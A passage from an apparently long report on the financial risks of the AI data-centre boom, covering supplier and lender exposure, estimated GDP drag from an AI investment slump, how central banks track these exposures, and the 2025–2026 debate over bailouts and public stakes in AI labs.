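| Nvidia | AI chips | 7.5% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 11.9% |
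| Dell | Servers | 12.9% |
| Micron | Memory chips | 14.2% |
| AMD | AI chips | 14.8% |

Dziurko reasons that cloud companies can adjust their spending and rely on other businesses, while their suppliers depend on that spending. By the same reasoning, hyperscalers' lenders are probably safer than suppliers' lenders.

The fall in Nvidia's share price also matters to neoclouds and their lenders, who rely on the company's investments and guarantees. A lower share price doesn't reduce the cash Nvidia has to honour its promises, but it would be a problem for those lenders if it reflected a lasting fall in chip sales.

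Debt had already begun to reprice in October, and weak borrowers were struggling to raise money, roughly in line with the predicted sequence. On November 5, Reuters reported that the price of default insurance on CoreWeave's debt had hit a record.

The later steps mostly did not happen. Even after the November fall, the Bank of England saw only limited spillovers to other markets, and Reuters quoted analysts who said volatility had not reached the extremes typical of a panic. ING's and HSBC's loan sales show lenders reducing their exposure to AI, but banks can do that while still lending to other industries.

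AI shares then rallied at the end of November. The rally is evidence against a large spiral of forced sales, in which falling prices would have kept forcing more investors to sell. Schmedders argues that it does nothing to solve the debt problem. Higher share prices don't make a half-empty data centre profitable, but they may help neoclouds that need to sell shares before anyone will lend to them.

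The November sell-off showed how investors react to bad news, but not what happens when suppliers lose a large part of their revenue, because the hyperscalers had not cut their spending sharply. Amazon still expected to invest around $220 billion in 2026, and suppliers still had orders to fill. A year of falling sales would make it much harder for many suppliers to pay their debts than a month of falling share prices would.

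### Do the losses stay with shareholders?

*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a set of notes from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that an AI bust would look more like 2001 than 2008. Using data up to the end of 2025, the notes find that American companies as a whole could pay for nearly all their investment out of current profits. If AI failed, shareholders would lose money, but there would be few unpaid debts to spread the losses to others.

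Since then, most of the biggest spenders have begun investing more cash than they generate and borrowing heavily. The notes include the caveat that the financial sector is good at hiding risks from this kind of data.

Shareholders have taken most of the losses so far. Public debt tied to advanced computing totals about $1.1 trillion. If all of it had lost 10% of its value since June, bondholders would have lost about $110 billion, less than 3% of the $4.2 trillion that shareholders lost. Losses on private loans would add to this, but those loans would have to fall very sharply in value to change the comparison.

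Shareholders' losses can still spread. In the ECB's simulation, most of the losses at insurers and pension funds come from shares and risky bonds, not private loans. Some other shareholders have borrowed to invest and may have to sell. Falling share prices also make it harder for neoclouds to raise money. A leveraged lender's losses can lead to asset sales several times as large, whereas a household that loses money may only spend slightly less.

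### How much growth would slow

EPI estimates the effect of such cutbacks on the economy. American households owned about $40 trillion of shares. If share prices fell from 40 times earnings to 30 times, with earnings unchanged, households would lose about $10 trillion. They typically spend about 2 cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose, so their spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Losing a dollar of housing wealth reduces spending by at least twice as much, which is one reason to expect less damage than in 2008.

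A fall in AI investment could do more harm, but estimates of the size of that investment vary widely. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues put US spending on data centres, their equipment and technology factories at 0.8% of GDP. The March 2026 version of Van Nieuwerburgh's projection put the annual cost of the buildout at 2.8%. The higher figure may be closer to spending in late 2026, since the five largest spenders' plans for the year equal about 2.7% of US GDP. Some of that money, however, goes abroad or to other projects.

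Cancelled orders for imported equipment don't reduce American GDP, because the equipment is made abroad. EPI suggests that a third or more of the equipment, by value, is imported. The estimates below assume that a third of all AI investment is spent on imports and that American households bear all the share losses.

| AI investment before the slump | How much of it stops | Loss of share wealth | Direct drag on US GDP |
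|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of GDP | Half | $4.2 trillion | About 0.5% |
| 2.8% of GDP | Half | $10 trillion | About 1.6% |
| 2.8% of GDP | All | $10 trillion | About 2.5% |

The American economy grew 2.2% in 2025. The first case would be unpleasant but probably wouldn't cause a recession. The second would leave little growth, and the third would wipe out more than a year's worth of growth. The second is the closest to past experience, since growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended.

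A complete halt within a year is unlikely because companies have already signed contracts for much of the work.

The estimates leave out what happens if lenders pull back or if laid-off workers spend less. A credit squeeze could be damaging because private credit funds lend mainly to small and medium-sized companies, which create many jobs. The BIS thinks the effects on the wider economy could be substantial, but gives no figure.

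Part of the damage would fall on the countries that make the equipment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues note that five firms brought in 43% of South Korea's export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have also benefited from high prices for AI-related exports. These economies could suffer from cancelled orders even if their banks had lent nothing to American data centres.

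Europe's exposure comes more through financial markets. European households, insurers and pension funds own American technology shares through global index funds, according to an ECB blog post described by Il Sole 24 Ore. ECB economists expected a slump to affect confidence, borrowing conditions and hiring as well as share prices.

Central banks would normally respond by cutting interest rates. The blog post warned that the interest rate environment could make it much harder to soften the shock, according to Central Banking's *Europe's stability at risk if AI bubble bursts*. By November, major central banks were raising rates because energy prices had pushed up inflation, the ECB reported. An AI slump would reduce demand for electricity, chips and construction workers, which should lower inflation and give central banks some room to cut rates. They would have less room if energy prices kept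 rising for other reasons.

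## How central banks watch the exposures, from the Beige Book to stability reports

To judge how much damage an AI slump could do, central banks need to know who has lent to whom and where those lenders got the money. They learn some of this by talking to businesses and investors, and some by requiring banks and funds to file data. They can learn of a change within weeks through conversations, while filings take longer but include dollar amounts.

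### What goes into the Beige Book

Eight times a year, the Federal Reserve summarizes many of its conversations with businesses in the Beige Book, a report on economic conditions. The Fed has twelve regional banks, each covering one district of the United States. Their staff interview business owners, bankers and community groups, send out online questionnaires and gather reports from the banks' directors. Each bank writes a few pages on its district, and one also writes a national summary. The Minneapolis bank wrote the summary for the September 2026 issue, using information received by August 24, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book* (2026).

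The regional banks choose their contacts for variety and reliability, not at random, so the answers aren't a statistical sample. The Beige Book describes most changes in words, from "slight" through "modest" and "moderate" to "robust". It has no figures for any lender's exposure to AI, and the views in it are those of the contacts, not those of Fed officials.

### Data centres in the 2026 issues

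The September issue contains 25 references to data centres and 19 to AI, by the count in CRE Daily's *Fed Beige Book Finds Modest Growth Led by Data Centers*. Nine of the twelve regional banks reported some effect of the AI buildout on construction, factories, freight or power:

| District | Building and orders | Power | Bank lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Exceptional demand for data-centre supplies from China | – | Slightly tighter standards for business loans and commercial mortgages |
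| Cleveland | Robust factory demand, led by data centres and defence | – | Robust growth in loan demand |
| Richmond | Worry about local bans on new data centres | A law firm busier with data-centre and energy projects | Stable demand |
| Atlanta | New industrial space filling rapidly, mostly for data centres | Strong energy demand from AI infrastructure | Construction lending up moderately, concentrated in data centres |
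| Chicago | Activity centred on data centres and other very large sites | – | Business loans up slightly, quality slightly lower |
| St. Louis | Construction slowing outside data centres | Rising demand for transmission upgrades | Strong demand |
| Minneapolis | Non-residential building concentrated in infrastructure and data centres | – | Fastest growth in commercial property loans |
| Kansas City | Sharp rise in steel prices, partly due to data centres | Historically strong electricity demand | Little change |
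| Dallas | More air freight because of demand for AI chips | – | Growth in all types of loan |

Only the Atlanta Fed linked bank lending directly to data centres, despite the year's heavy borrowing. The choice of contacts may explain this. Some of the banks that arrange the largest AI loans are based in New York, but the New York Fed's lending report came from small and medium-sized regional banks. Private credit funds barely appear in the issue.

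The Beige Book is more useful for finding people who depend on AI without having lent to it. One contact in the Chicago district said that "without data centers, construction would be in a recession". A local bank that has lent to an electrical contractor there could lose money in an AI slump even if it has never financed a data centre, and a count of AI loans would not include that exposure.

The reports on power and costs matter to lenders too. Contacts in the Kansas City district said technology companies cared more about "speed to power" than about the price of power. Many new projects include their own power plants, which makes electricity more expensive and delays the projects, because factories that make generating equipment are at capacity. Some customers can leave a data-centre contract if the site opens six months late, so a developer can lose its tenant if a turbine arrives late.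 Builders also face higher costs. A Maryland construction company gave its workers a 35% raise to keep them, and a builder of several data centres in the Minneapolis district saw aluminium and steel prices rise by 5% to 10%. On a $100 million project, a 10% overrun means the developer or the bank has to find another $10 million before any rent comes in.

Only San Francisco's report contained any hint about AI companies' future income. Businesses there had become more careful about using paid AI tools as they weighed the growing cost against the benefits. This is weak evidence, since sales can grow rapidly even if a few customers are cautious, but lenders to AI labs ultimately depend on such spending decisions for repayment.

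investingLive, a financial news site, reported that data centres were already lifting construction and manufacturing in the Cleveland district in March. They were still supporting both industries in October, according to 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. But the number of districts the Federal Reserve counted as growing fell from eleven in July to ten in September and nine in October.

By November the number had fallen to eight, according to *November 2026* (2026) from economyxAI Sector Watch, a website that summarizes and scores each issue. Factories in the Cleveland and Dallas districts still had strong orders, partly because of data centres. But construction had declined nationally, which 央广网, a Chinese news site, attributes to higher borrowing and building costs. Loan demand was subdued, and banks in the New York, St. Louis and Dallas districts had tightened their standards. Strong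 factory orders are compatible with tighter credit, because a factory can stay busy for months on orders that customers placed before credit tightened.

In September the Atlanta Fed reported strong energy demand from AI infrastructure. *Beige Book Finds Modest Growth amid Ongoing Cost Pressures* (Davidson, 2026) reports that by November, utilities in the Southeast called future demand uncertain because data centres were becoming more expensive to build and planning was getting more complicated.

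### A warning two months early

The Richmond Fed reported on September 2 that contacts around Washington, DC, were alarmed by moratoriums on data centres and feared a slowdown in construction and investment. On November 5, AI shares had their sharpest fall of the autumn because investors feared the same slowdown across the country.

A reader of the September issue could have learned about the risk, but not its size. Contacts couldn't say how much capacity was in danger, and UBS's analysts produced an estimate only after the elections. Every issue of the Beige Book also contains dozens of worries, most of which never lead to a market fall.

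Imprecise wording also limits the Beige Book. When the Atlanta Fed reports that construction lending grew "moderately", the increase could be $2 billion or $20 billion. The Fed's contacts can sometimes report that a borrower is in trouble, but they can seldom say who ends up holding the debt, how much that holder has borrowed, or whether anyone can force a sale.

### Filings that count the money

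American banks file a quarterly "call report" that breaks down their loans by type. The larger banks also have to separate their loans to non-bank financial firms by kind of borrower, such as private equity funds. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report Overview* (2026) lists a special section on changes to how it classifies these firms. The call report has no category for AI. A loan to build a data centre goes under commercial construction, a loan to a neocloud under business lending, and a loan to a private credit fund under non-bank finance, even though all three could depend on the same customer.

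The largest US banks give the Fed much more detail in a confidential list of their corporate loans of $1 million or more. The ECB has a similar database, AnaCredit, for the euro area. Supervisors can use these lists to add up what several banks have lent to one borrower, but special-purpose vehicles make this harder. For example, a search for Meta would not find a loan to Beignet or Sopaipilla unless somebody had recorded that Meta was the tenant.

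Every quarter, the Fed also asks senior loan officers at up to 80 large American banks, and some foreign ones, whether they have tightened their lending standards and whether demand for loans has changed. If 15 out of 60 banks tighten and three loosen, the Fed subtracts the 5% that loosened from the 25% that tightened and reports that a net 20% tightened. The survey is a better guide to changes over time than the Beige Book because its questions stay largely the same, but it doesn't measure how much the banks stand to lose.

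Hedge funds above a certain size report their assets, their borrowing and how quickly investors and lenders can withdraw their money to US regulators on a confidential form. These facts determine whether a fund might have to sell in a hurry. But the form generally groups holdings by type, so a regulator may learn that a fund owns $2 billion of corporate bonds without learning how many of them are Oracle's. Private credit funds report less detail.

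Regulators know much more about borrowing against government bonds than about loans to AI data centres. In November, the Bank of England reported that hedge funds' net borrowing through repo had fallen somewhat since July. Even with such data, it also drew on information from traders and investors to conclude that hedge funds cutting their debts had helped to push up French government bond yields. Loans to AI data centres seldom trade, and supervisors have neither the same data on them nor many traders to ask.

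A stress test combines such data with an imagined crisis. Every year the Fed applies a hypothetical recession to the largest banks' loans and estimates whether the banks would have enough capital left. The results depend on which losses the designers include, and the ECB's exercise in May did not include a data-centre slump.

Supervisors can fill some of these gaps by asking lenders directly, as the ECB did in early 2026. A supervisor could ask each bank how much it would lose if Oracle stopped paying rent, including losses on construction loans, undrawn credit lines, swaps and loans to funds. No standard form produces that figure. But banks may define AI lending differently, and supervisors rarely publish each bank's answers.

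The Bank of England has gone further by including investors. In December 2025 it began an exercise that asks banks, private-market fund managers and their investors how they would react to a severe downturn. The Bank can then find out before a crisis if every fund plans to sell loans to the same insurers and those insurers plan to stop buying. But firms may behave differently when their own money is at risk.

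### Ten people worried about AI

Twice a year, the New York Fed asks market professionals which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months would do the most harm to the functioning of the US financial system. Respondents can name more than one, and 50% named AI in the survey of March and April 2026. The Federal Reserve reported 30% for autumn 2025 and 9% for spring 2025.

The percentage increase represents only about three more people. The autumn 2025 survey had 23 contacts and the spring 2026 survey had 20, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of its May stability report, so the number citing AI rose from about seven to ten. The contacts work at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and advisory firms, so they know the markets well, but a change in who took part could easily explain the difference.

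Contacts who cited AI worried about high share prices, about investment that companies increasingly paid for with debt, and about jobs. AI also came up under other headings. Some contacts worried that it would damage private credit funds' borrowers, and several thought doubts about AI valuations could set off a wider market fall. The percentage for AI alone may therefore understate how many contacts were worried about it.

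In the spring 2026 survey, taken soon after the Iran conflict broke out, contacts still ranked geopolitical risks and an oil shock first. They answered well before the autumn's loan sales and share price falls, so the survey is a poor guide to their current views.

### How far the official verdicts agree

| Institution | Reassuring finding | Main concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Corporate bond spreads still below their long-run medians in late October | Rapid growth of debt tied to advanced computing |
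| Bank of England | British financial system resilient in November, with limited spillovers between markets | Complex and opaque financing that could spread stress |
| ECB | Euro area banks not materially exposed to AI assets in November | Spillovers from non-banks, and companies' off-balance-sheet promises |
| IMF | AI could make the economy more productive | Abrupt market falls if profits disappoint, and leverage among both borrowers and investors |

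The four institutions agree more than their language suggests. Those that have assessed the banks consider them sound, and none predicts a crisis. All four worry about links between firms that they can only partly measure.

These institutions focus on different risks partly because they have different jobs. The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks, so it has good reason to look first at what those banks have lent. The Bank of England oversees a financial centre where many foreign banks and funds do business with one another, and it puts more weight on how trouble might spread. The IMF monitors the world economy and is more concerned with how growth would suffer if AI fell short of expectations.

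The Fed's position has changed most during the year. In early 2026 its staff worried more about high share prices than AI debt. In May the Fed found the financial system resilient overall and the banking sector sound, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed report* (2026). The chapter on near-term risks discussed three threats in detail: cyberattacks, a long conflict in the Middle East and higher long-term interest rates. AI financing was not one of them, although contacts had raised it in the survey in the same chapter. By November, the Fed was counting the debt of AI companies and their suppliers and measuring their share of the bond market.

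Events support some of this shift. AI shares lost trillions of dollars between June and November, and the financial system absorbed the loss. AI debt has not had a comparable test, because no large borrower has defaulted. Share prices still matter because weaker companies need to sell shares before they can borrow.

A central bank can monitor part of the risk from AI without labelling it as AI, as the Fed's May discussion of long-term interest rates shows. The Fed warned that higher rates would increase costs for indebted companies that need to refinance and reduce the value of fixed-rate assets. Neoclouds are among those companies, and investors in 30-year hyperscaler bonds hold such assets.

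The Fed under its chair, Kevin Warsh, has drawn criticism because its AI task force does not cover financial stability. I doubt this harms monitoring much, since the staff who write the stability report already study AI debt. It could matter more for policy, because if the Fed considers AI's benefits for growth separately from the debt behind them, officials might underestimate how much of the growth depends on continued borrowing.

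When the Bank of England calls the British system "resilient", it is describing how the system coped with the shocks of 2026, which did not include a hyperscaler abandoning its leases. The Bank also warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks, so private losses of the same size could be harder to contain than they would have been a few years ago.

### Following one bond through the records

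The main gaps become clear if one tries to follow a single Hyperion bond. Meta's guarantee is in its footnotes and Pimco's holdings are in regulatory filings, but the investors who bought from Pimco are harder to trace:

- A US life insurer would list the bond in its annual filing.
- A hedge fund would probably include it in a confidential total for corporate bonds.
- A foreign pension fund might not report it to any American regulator.

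If the buyer had borrowed against the bond, that loan would appear in different records, if at all. A supervisor would have to match the loan records with the bond records to find out whether a fall in the bond's price could force the buyer to sell.

Private placements are even harder to monitor. The Fed's count of AI debt leaves out many of them, and outsiders may not know a deal's interest rate, its collateral or the lender's right to demand early repayment.

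The easiest improvement would be to have banks report the main tenant and any guarantor for every large loan to a special-purpose vehicle. Supervisors could then add up all the loans that depend on Oracle or Meta. Banks should already have this information, since the Basel rules on large exposures require them to consider whether a landlord and its tenant are connected.

Hyperscalers could also publish one table of everything they have promised to pay, year by year, with separate lines for debt, leases, purchases and guarantees. The table would need to show where two promises cover the same debt, as Meta's rent and guarantee do at Hyperion. Analysts could then stop piecing together estimates from footnotes and better judge how quickly each company could cut its spending.

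Regulators have to cooperate to find out who ultimately holds the debt, because banks, insurers and funds report to different authorities, often in different countries. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the major economies, set up a task force in 2025 to improve data on non-banks. A shared identifier for each loan would help, as long as it stayed with the loan when a bank sold it or bought credit protection on it.

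Borrowers and funds have reasonable objections to publishing everything. Some borrowers choose private lenders partly to keep their terms secret from competitors, and other traders could bet against a fund that had to reveal a large losing position. Confidential reports to supervisors would avoid both problems. But investors would still have to price the debt without that information, and if they couldn't tell sound borrowers from weak ones, they might stop lending to both.

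## Whether AI firms are expected to be bailed out

Investors who can't tell sound AI borrowers from weak ones might still lend to both if they expected the government to cover their losses. This expectation is called an implicit guarantee when the government has made no legal promise to rescue the firm or its creditors. A bailout is public money, or a public promise of it, that spares a failing firm's creditors or owners from losses.

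### How banks became too big to fail

The phrase "too big to fail" caught on in 1984, after US authorities protected all the depositors and creditors of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank facing a run. The regulator of national banks then told Congress, in effect, that the government would not let the eleven largest ones fail. Continental's shareholders lost almost everything, so the phrase originally described protection for a bank's lenders more than for its owners.

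Governments protect a bank's lenders mainly because of how fast a bank can collapse. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while the loans the bank has made may not come due for years. If depositors see one bank's customers lose money, they may withdraw their money from other banks too. Households and companies also need banks to make payments, and they can't wait months for a court to decide who gets paid.

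An AI company would usually fail more slowly than a bank. Its bondholders can't demand their money before the due date unless the company breaks the bonds' terms. A bankruptcy court can hold off creditors while the company keeps operating, then cancel some of the debt or turn it into shares. The data centres can keep running under new owners. In *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), argued that there is no parallel between banks and tech giants, because failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley.

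That argument applies better to an AI lab or a neocloud than to the banks and insurers that lend to them. *A Fed official is asking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, was asking whether AI was becoming another sector too big to fail. Schmid wanted policymakers to start discussing the industry's effect on the whole economy, which falls well short of promising to rescue it.

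### Size, lenders and China

People who expect a rescue usually have one of three reasons in mind, and each would justify helping somebody different.

The most obvious reason to expect a bailout is the companies' size. Casar (2026) states in a House resolution against bailouts that ten or fewer AI-related companies are together worth more than $27 trillion, over 80% of a year's US GDP. But market value measures how much shareholders could lose, and a government can keep a company open without restoring its share price. Investment is a better measure of what the economy would lose. But to keep investment going, the government would have to pay for data centres that companies no longer thought worth building. It could support jobs more directly by spending on something else or by cutting taxes.

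An article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI Becoming 'Too Big to Fail'?* compares OpenAI with Chrysler and General Motors, which the government rescued, and notes that few people worried about the failure of Pets.com in the dot-com boom. OpenAI is closer to the carmakers in economic weight, but the carmakers' many factory workers would have lost their jobs at once. Much of the employment that depends on OpenAI is in construction and equipment, and would shrink anyway if nobody wanted more data centres.

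AI companies' links to lenders are a better reason for the government to act, but not necessarily to help the AI companies themselves. If Oracle's troubles threatened a bank, the government could support the bank and let Oracle's own creditors take their losses. Business partners may step in before the government does. A rescue by Microsoft or Nvidia would cost taxpayers nothing, though it would move the risk onto another company that lenders also rely on.

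The third reason is competition with China. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which Britain propped up in the 1770s because its collapse would have ruined investors and weakened the empire. An AI lab that seems indispensable to the United States might expect similar treatment, but Leicht warns that labs that overuse this argument could undermine support for AI policy in general. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that promoting national monopolies hasn't always made countries more competitive.

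A government that considers AI vital would want to keep a failing company's models, chips and researchers, but it wouldn't have to protect the people who financed the company. It could let the company go bankrupt, block a sale to a foreign buyer and lend enough to keep the computers running in the meantime. The researchers would be the hardest to keep, since they can quit. The strategic argument for a bailout gets stronger if several labs fail together, because there may then be no healthy American company to hire the staff and take over the work.

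### What an expected rescue is worth

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion and has a 3% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. To break even, the lenders must charge 3% × 60%, or 1.8 percentage points a year, more than they would on a safe loan.

Now suppose lenders expect the government to cover their losses in one default out of three. They then expect to lose money in only 2% of years instead of 3%, so they need 1.2 points of extra interest instead of 1.8. The company saves 0.6 points, or $60 million a year, even though the government has not spent or promised anything.

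| Expected chance of rescue after a default | Fair compensation for lenders | Company's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points | $0 |
| One in three | 1.2 points | $60 million |
| Two in three | 0.6 points | $120 million |
| Certain | 0 points | $180 million |

If the lenders are right, taxpayers are paying for this. In the second row, they have a 1% chance each year of owing $6 billion, which averages out to the same $60 million a year. The cost doesn't appear in any budget until the year they have to pay it.

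The guarantee also changes which projects a company chooses. Suppose a bolder plan would earn an extra $150 million a year but double the chance of default to 6%. If lenders expected no rescue, they would charge another 1.8 percentage points, or $180 million, and the company would drop the plan. With a one-in-three chance of rescue, they would charge only $120 million more, and the plan would look profitable. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss.

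Safe companies gain little from such a guarantee. If Microsoft had a 0.2% chance of default, the same one-in-three chance of rescue would save it about $4 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Companies that might actually fail, such as neoclouds and labs, gain the most.

### Do market prices show a discount?

The best-known prices and official studies of AI debt do not show a discount for an expected bailout. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded roughly 14% to 15% in November 2026, more than lenders would demand if they felt sure of a rescue. The cost of insuring against a default by Nvidia reached a record in the summer, after the company announced a wave of deals that Stanciuc puts at $750 billion. The cost of default insurance on Oracle, SpaceX and Meta also reached records in October.

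These prices can't rule out a small discount. The price of default insurance can rise even if buyers expect some government help, because it would have risen more without that expectation. Measuring the discount requires knowing what the debt would cost if nobody expected a rescue. That is easier to estimate for banks, since some rating agencies assess a bank's own strength separately from the state support they expect it to receive.

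Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charged AI companies almost the same spread as other borrowers. An expected bailout could explain this, but most of these AI companies were fairly small, and it is hard to see why lenders would expect Washington to save them.

Political news could provide a better test if it changed only investors' expectations of a bailout. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt hit a record on November 5, 2026, two days after Democrats opposed to AI bailouts won the midterm elections. One would expect such a rise if investors had been counting on a rescue. But they also feared that Democrats would stop data-centre construction, and that fear is enough to explain the rise.

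### The "backstop" remark

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House science office to ask for more federal support. OpenAI (2025) told officials that its Stargate programme already had six announced sites, with more than $400 billion of investment planned over three years. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, suggested extending a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

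The letter also covered loan guarantees. According to Latitude Media, an energy news site, OpenAI wanted grants, loans or guarantees for industries such as copper, where Chinese investment was distorting the market. A critical letter to the administration, published by the Senate Banking Committee, says instead that the guarantees or grants could prop up OpenAI's own risky investments in data centres. A guarantee for a copper producer would help OpenAI only indirectly, by making its supplies cheaper or more reliable, whereas a guarantee on a data-centre loan would protect lenders to OpenAI's projects.

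On November 5, nine days after the letter, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted an ecosystem of banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help it pay for advanced chips, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. She said the word had "muddied the point", which was that industry and government both had a part to play in building capacity.

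David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote in a post quoted by ITPro that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that "If one fails, others will take its place."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote in a post that "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. The technology site CIOL reported that Altman made an exception for catastrophes where only a government could act effectively, such as a nationwide cyberattack carried out with AI. That exception concerns harm done by AI, so it doesn't commit anyone to repaying OpenAI's lenders.

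A few weeks later Sacks sounded less relaxed about a downturn, posting that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and adding, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, treats this post and Friar's remark as the quiet start of a bailout campaign.

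Sacks's two posts are compatible, because other labs can replace OpenAI if it fails alone but not if investors give up on the whole industry. Still, the second post gives a reason for the government to support AI spending in a slump, and a lender could reasonably find that somewhat reassuring. Friar's remark is harder to read as a plan for a rescue. A federal guarantee agreed in advance would have made OpenAI's borrowing cheaper from the first day, so even a healthy company would want one.

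### Proposals for public stakes

In June 2026 President Trump suggested that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calling the idea "a partnership in this revolution". Senator Bernie Sanders had made much the same argument days earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*), and wanted the public to own half (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan found no legal mechanism for doing the same with the AI labs.

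*Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes one version, a Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the July news that OpenAI might hand over 5%. At June's valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth about $42 billion, and the half in Sanders's version would be worth $425 billion.

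Trump ruled out nationalizing the labs in an interview with TIME published on October 1. Asked about taking shares, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that," and added that the government had made about $60 billion on its 10% of Intel (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in the company.

Donated shares would give OpenAI no cash to pay its debts, and the government, as a shareholder, would not normally have to cover the company's losses. Public ownership could still make creditors expect a rescue, because a president who had praised the stake as a good investment might lend the company more public money rather than let the stake fall to zero. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that such stakes would concentrate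 even more power in Washington.

Public ownership could also come after a failure. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that if investors decide the two companies are worthless, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This would rescue the technology and could leave the shareholders with nothing. Whether it amounted to a bailout would depend on how much the government paid the companies' creditors.

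### Subsidies that critics call bailouts

Critics often use "bailout" for help that arrives well before any failure. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply the word to a bill they say is full of giveaways to the AI industry. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that a bailout was arguably already under way. Different kinds of support reach different people at different times, so it helps to distinguish them.

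| Kind of support | When public money is at stake | Who benefits | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | As companies invest | Companies, and indirectly their lenders | A 35% tax credit for data centres |
| Public ownership | When the government buys shares, or if donated shares lose value | Taxpayers, if the shares rise | 5% of OpenAI |
| Loan guarantee | After a default, under a promise made earlier | Lenders, and borrowers through cheaper debt | Friar's federal "backstop" |
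| Bailout | During a failure | Creditors, and sometimes owners | An emergency loan to a failing lab |

A subsidy can cost far more than an implicit guarantee. If all of Stargate's planned $400 billion had qualified for the tax credit, the government would have given up $140 billion. Much of that spending probably would not have qualified, but even a tenth of the credit, $14 billion, would far exceed the $60 million a year in the earlier example.

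The critics have a point that one kind of support can lead to another. Subsidies encourage companies to build more, and a bigger industry is harder to let fail. A tax credit can also keep a weak company going for a while, although once enacted it is normally open to strong companies too. But a subsidy gives creditors no assurance of repayment, and that assurance is what matters for moral hazard among lenders.

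### Who opposes a rescue, and who might accept one

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, published "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail" in the Wall Street Journal on November 19, 2026. In a summary of the article, Schiff (2026) says AI shows great promise but poses a systemic risk to the economy, and he asks Congress to make clear that taxpayers won't fund a bailout. He also planned a Senate resolution against rescuing "corporations and wealthy investors taking speculative bets on the AI boom", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). In a December 1 video, *AI Isn’t Too Big to Fail*, Schiff (2026) warned that a financial crisis could follow if tech companies can't pay back their investors.

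Schiff therefore warns that AI failures could cause a crisis but promises not to pay for one. These positions are consistent only if the government can contain the crisis another way, such as by supporting banks or helping households that lose income.

In late October, House Democrats Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, introduced a resolution with 11 colleagues. It would put the House on record against emergency loans, capital injections and debt guarantees for insolvent AI firms and for financial firms exposed to them. Failed AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and executives who broke the law would pay penalties.

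The resolution's sponsors want federal help to go to workers and retirees, including spending on jobs and stronger unemployment insurance. Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) also lists protection for people with pension and retirement funds. This could conflict with the sponsors' opposition to a bailout, because pension funds own AI debt. If the government topped up a fund that had lost money on data-centre loans, it would be covering some creditors' losses. It could limit the problem by paying retirees directly, up to a fixed amount each, and not covering the rest of the fund's losses.

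The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes the executive branch, takes the hardest line against a bailout. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), it asks Democrats to refuse the industry public funds under any circumstance. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, two of its members, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), rely largely on the politics of 2008. They say the Obama administration suffered for years because voters thought it had rescued bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. That is a good reason for a politician to refuse a bailout, but it doesn't show that refusing would do less economic damage than a bailout would.

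Dean Baker, an economist who supports the House resolution, is slightly more open to a bailout. He wants any bailout after an AI collapse to benefit the whole country rather than the billionaires who caused it.

In public, the administration and the industry's leaders agree with much of this. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, and Altman has said that OpenAI should fail if it can't fix its mistakes. They differ from the Democrats over how much to help AI companies while those companies are healthy. Altman made his statement when OpenAI could still raise money easily. A chief executive with a few weeks of cash left would have good reason to ask for help, as would the company's lenders.

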